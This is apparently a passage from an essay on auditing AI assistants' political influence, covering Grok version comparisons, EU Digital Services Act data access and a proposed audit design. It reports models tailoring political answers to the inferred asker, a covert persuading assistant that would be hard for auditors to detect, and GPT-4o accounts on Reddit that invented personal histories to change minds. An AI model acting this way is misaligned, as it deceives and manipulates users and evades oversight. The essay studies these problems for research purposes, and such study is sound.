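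A comparison of two versions of xAI's Grok shows how an average can hide a change. With refusals counted as 5, the average fell only from 5.10 for Grok 3 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3. But Grok 3's rare answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3 gave liberal users answers between 3.9 and 4.7. Timoneda describes the new version as more conservative. The answers to liberals fit that description, but moderately conservative users got less restrictive answers than before (3.6, up from 1.9). Some of the Grok 3 averages are based on very few answers, and nobody can collect more because xAI no longer offers that version.

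Timoneda queried the closed models through their companies' APIs and ran the open ones locally. Consumer apps can add their own instructions, filters and memory, so people who use the apps may get different answers. Vasilyev's approach avoids this problem but gives the researcher less control.

### Personalization and memory

A model may also adapt its answers to the auditor. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. When the prompt included no information about the person asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of questions. The share fell to 14–43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican. It rose to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, a smaller change, though the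 share had less room to rise.

The models also seemed to make assumptions about the person when they had no such information. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, they chose the one favored by Democrats 75% of the time. A standard audit may therefore measure how a model answers someone it takes to be a researcher. If the score changes after an update, the model may have changed only how it answers researchers.

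The covert assistant in the basic-income experiment would have been particularly hard to detect. In principle, outsiders could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes, as Velez and colleagues argue. Basic income came up in 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, so an auditor who held 90 similar conversations would have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the auditor wouldn't know to look for basic income, and one brief mention would seem harmless. The assistant also argued against whatever each user believed, so its arguments would have largely canceled out when averaged over supporters and opponents.

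Assistants' memory of earlier conversations makes tracking harder still. Vasilyev used a fresh temporary chat each time, which keeps earlier conversations from affecting the answers but also excludes the personal history that shapes what regular users see. Auditors can create accounts with invented histories, but each account adds to the number of answers they must collect. Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. With 200 questions, 20 repeats and five assistants, one round takes 20,000 answers. Ten invented users would raise that to 200,000, and weekly rounds would bring the total to more than 10 million a year. Those ten would still represent very few of the people who have told an assistant about personal matters such as divorce, work and religion.

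No audit shows whether anyone's beliefs changed. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) lists this among its limitations and suggests showing the models' collected answers to participants in an experiment.

### What companies have to share

Auditors can collect answers without a company's help, but only the company knows how many people received similar answers. Anthropic's pilot with outside teams was voluntary. Metaxa and Engler doubt that researchers can rely on voluntary cooperation, because social media companies repeatedly changed or restricted access to their data. Metaxa and Engler also want legal protection for auditors, since some of these companies have taken researchers to court.

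The European Union now has a rule that covers an assistant, at least in part. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties begin in January 2027. Researchers will then have two routes:

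- Under Article 40(4), researchers who pass a vetting process can request data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and public debate.
- Under Article 40(12), researchers who have not been vetted, including those at nonprofits, can obtain whatever is publicly accessible on the service's interface.

The vetted route matters more for studying persuasion, because conversations with an assistant are mostly private. A team might request weekly counts of the people in each country who received answers about an election. It is uncertain how much data OpenAI will have to provide. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the rest of the chat service could count as a "related system", but the Commission has not decided whether it does.

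Google's AI Overviews are part of a search engine that the law already covers. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using the vetted route to study whether the overviews take visitors away from news sites.

### The dispute over real-world effects

Some writers think the effects are too small to justify much alarm. Felix Simon, who studies AI and society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. The argument is strongest for a campaign that has to find an audience. But Simon also cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. If that is right, limited attention restricts how far a campaign can expand its use of chatbots but doesn't make them poor value for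 money.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect in the real world. The main example is the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

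This inference is weak. Polls can miss because they misjudge who will vote or because one party's supporters are less willing to answer, and an error of four points could hide a shift of one point in the other direction. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Polls in October would also already reflect any opinions that advertisements had changed in September, so only persuasion after the last polls would make Republicans do better than the polls predicted. Even if advertisements made with AI failed to persuade voters, that would reveal little about the effect of a conversation with an AI assistant.

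Effects of this size are too small to detect in election results. Even if nothing else changed between two separate polls, each would need about 39,000 respondents to detect a shift of one percentage point with 80% power.

Tadepalli has better evidence from a campaign in which a chatbot texted voters, because it measures reach directly. Only 1.7% of the voters replied. If everyone who replied had a full conversation, and it raised support among them by 13 percentage points, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, support among all the voters contacted would rise by about 0.2 points. That could decide a very close race, but it is far from mass persuasion.

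The essay also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, none of which reached a substantial real audience. This is reasonable evidence that many such operations fail, but it is less informative about successful ones, because OpenAI can report only the operations it detects and is less likely to detect those that attract no suspicion. The same problem applies to Tadepalli's observation that bot accounts on social media seem unconvincing, since readers may not recognize the convincing ones as bots.

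In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch, a writer at the research organization Forethought, places the persuasiveness of present AI somewhere between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional persuader, but stresses that this is hard to know. Experiments use contrived settings, and newer models are in use by the time the results are published. The experiments may also understate what a model can do, partly because ethics committees won't let researchers have it lie to people.

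In Linch's most striking example, researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts based on GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The researchers let the model invent personal histories, including that of a rape victim, and the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters had put the same model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile. The two tests had different judges, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of lying. The Zurich experiment does show that AI can persuade people outside a paid study, though these people had asked for arguments.

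Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. This is defensible for very large effects, which would be hard to overlook, but it can't rule out a one-point shift, which nobody would notice without a study designed to find it. Simon and Tadepalli's point about attention also applies differently to a company that owns a popular assistant. People already use the assistant every day, but the company lacks conversations about the subject it wants to influence.

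### A combined design

Suppose a company is about to release a new version of its assistant, and an independent team wants to know whether the new version will change users' opinions. The team could combine four kinds of evidence, starting several months before the release.

| Part | What the team does | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Puts 200 questions to the old and new versions every week and 20 of them every day, with varied user histories | Which answers changed, and for whom |
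| Logs | Has the company count the distinct users who discuss each subject, and checks a sample of its labels with users' permission | How many people were exposed |
| Linked panel | Surveys about 7,000 users before and after the release, with permission to see their conversations and browsing | What they believe, and whether they check answers |
| Randomized holdout | Has the company keep a random half of the panel on the old version for three months | What their beliefs would have been without the change |

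The holdout group gives researchers a comparison when a change would otherwise reach everyone at once. It also keeps the old version running, so auditors can ask both versions the same question on the same day, which Timoneda could not do with Grok. The final survey needs 5,600 people, in the two groups of 2,800 calculated earlier. If 81% answer it, as in the basic-income experiment, the team has to start with about 7,000.

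Each part makes the others more efficient. If the audit shows that only the answers about rent control have changed, the team can make rent control its main test and avoid the stricter significance threshold needed for testing 50 topics. It should still ask about the other topics, in case the audit missed something.

The team can use the logs to choose whom to survey. If 2% of all users encounter the new arguments about rent control, and their views shift by 0.07 SD (the estimated effect on exposed users in the basic-income experiment), a random sample of users would need about 1.6 million people per group. If the team instead picks people whose earlier conversations suggest that half of them will encounter the arguments, it needs about 2,600 per group. The result then applies to people who often discuss housing, and the team has to use the logs to estimate the effect on everyone else. To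 protect privacy, software could select the panel without telling the researchers why it chose each person.

Three months is too short to detect a slow drift in opinion. If each version shifts opinion by 0.01 SD, the change will be too small to detect in any single comparison. But after four versions, people who had kept the original for a year would differ from other users by about 0.04 SD. Some of this group would probably leave because their assistant had become outdated, so the team should recruit more of them at the start and keep surveying those who leave.

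To learn how an assistant affects people who otherwise wouldn't have one, the team could also offer free access to a random half of a group of non-users, much as researchers are doing with students in Benin.

A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have little reason to cooperate. Outsiders could still run the audit and survey a panel whose members install a browser extension. They could also have those members ask a few set questions from their own accounts, which contain the personal history that invented users lack. For AI Overviews, they could create the holdout group themselves by hiding the summaries, as Agarwal and Sen did. For an assistant, the random holdout would require the company's consent or a law that compels the company to cooperate.
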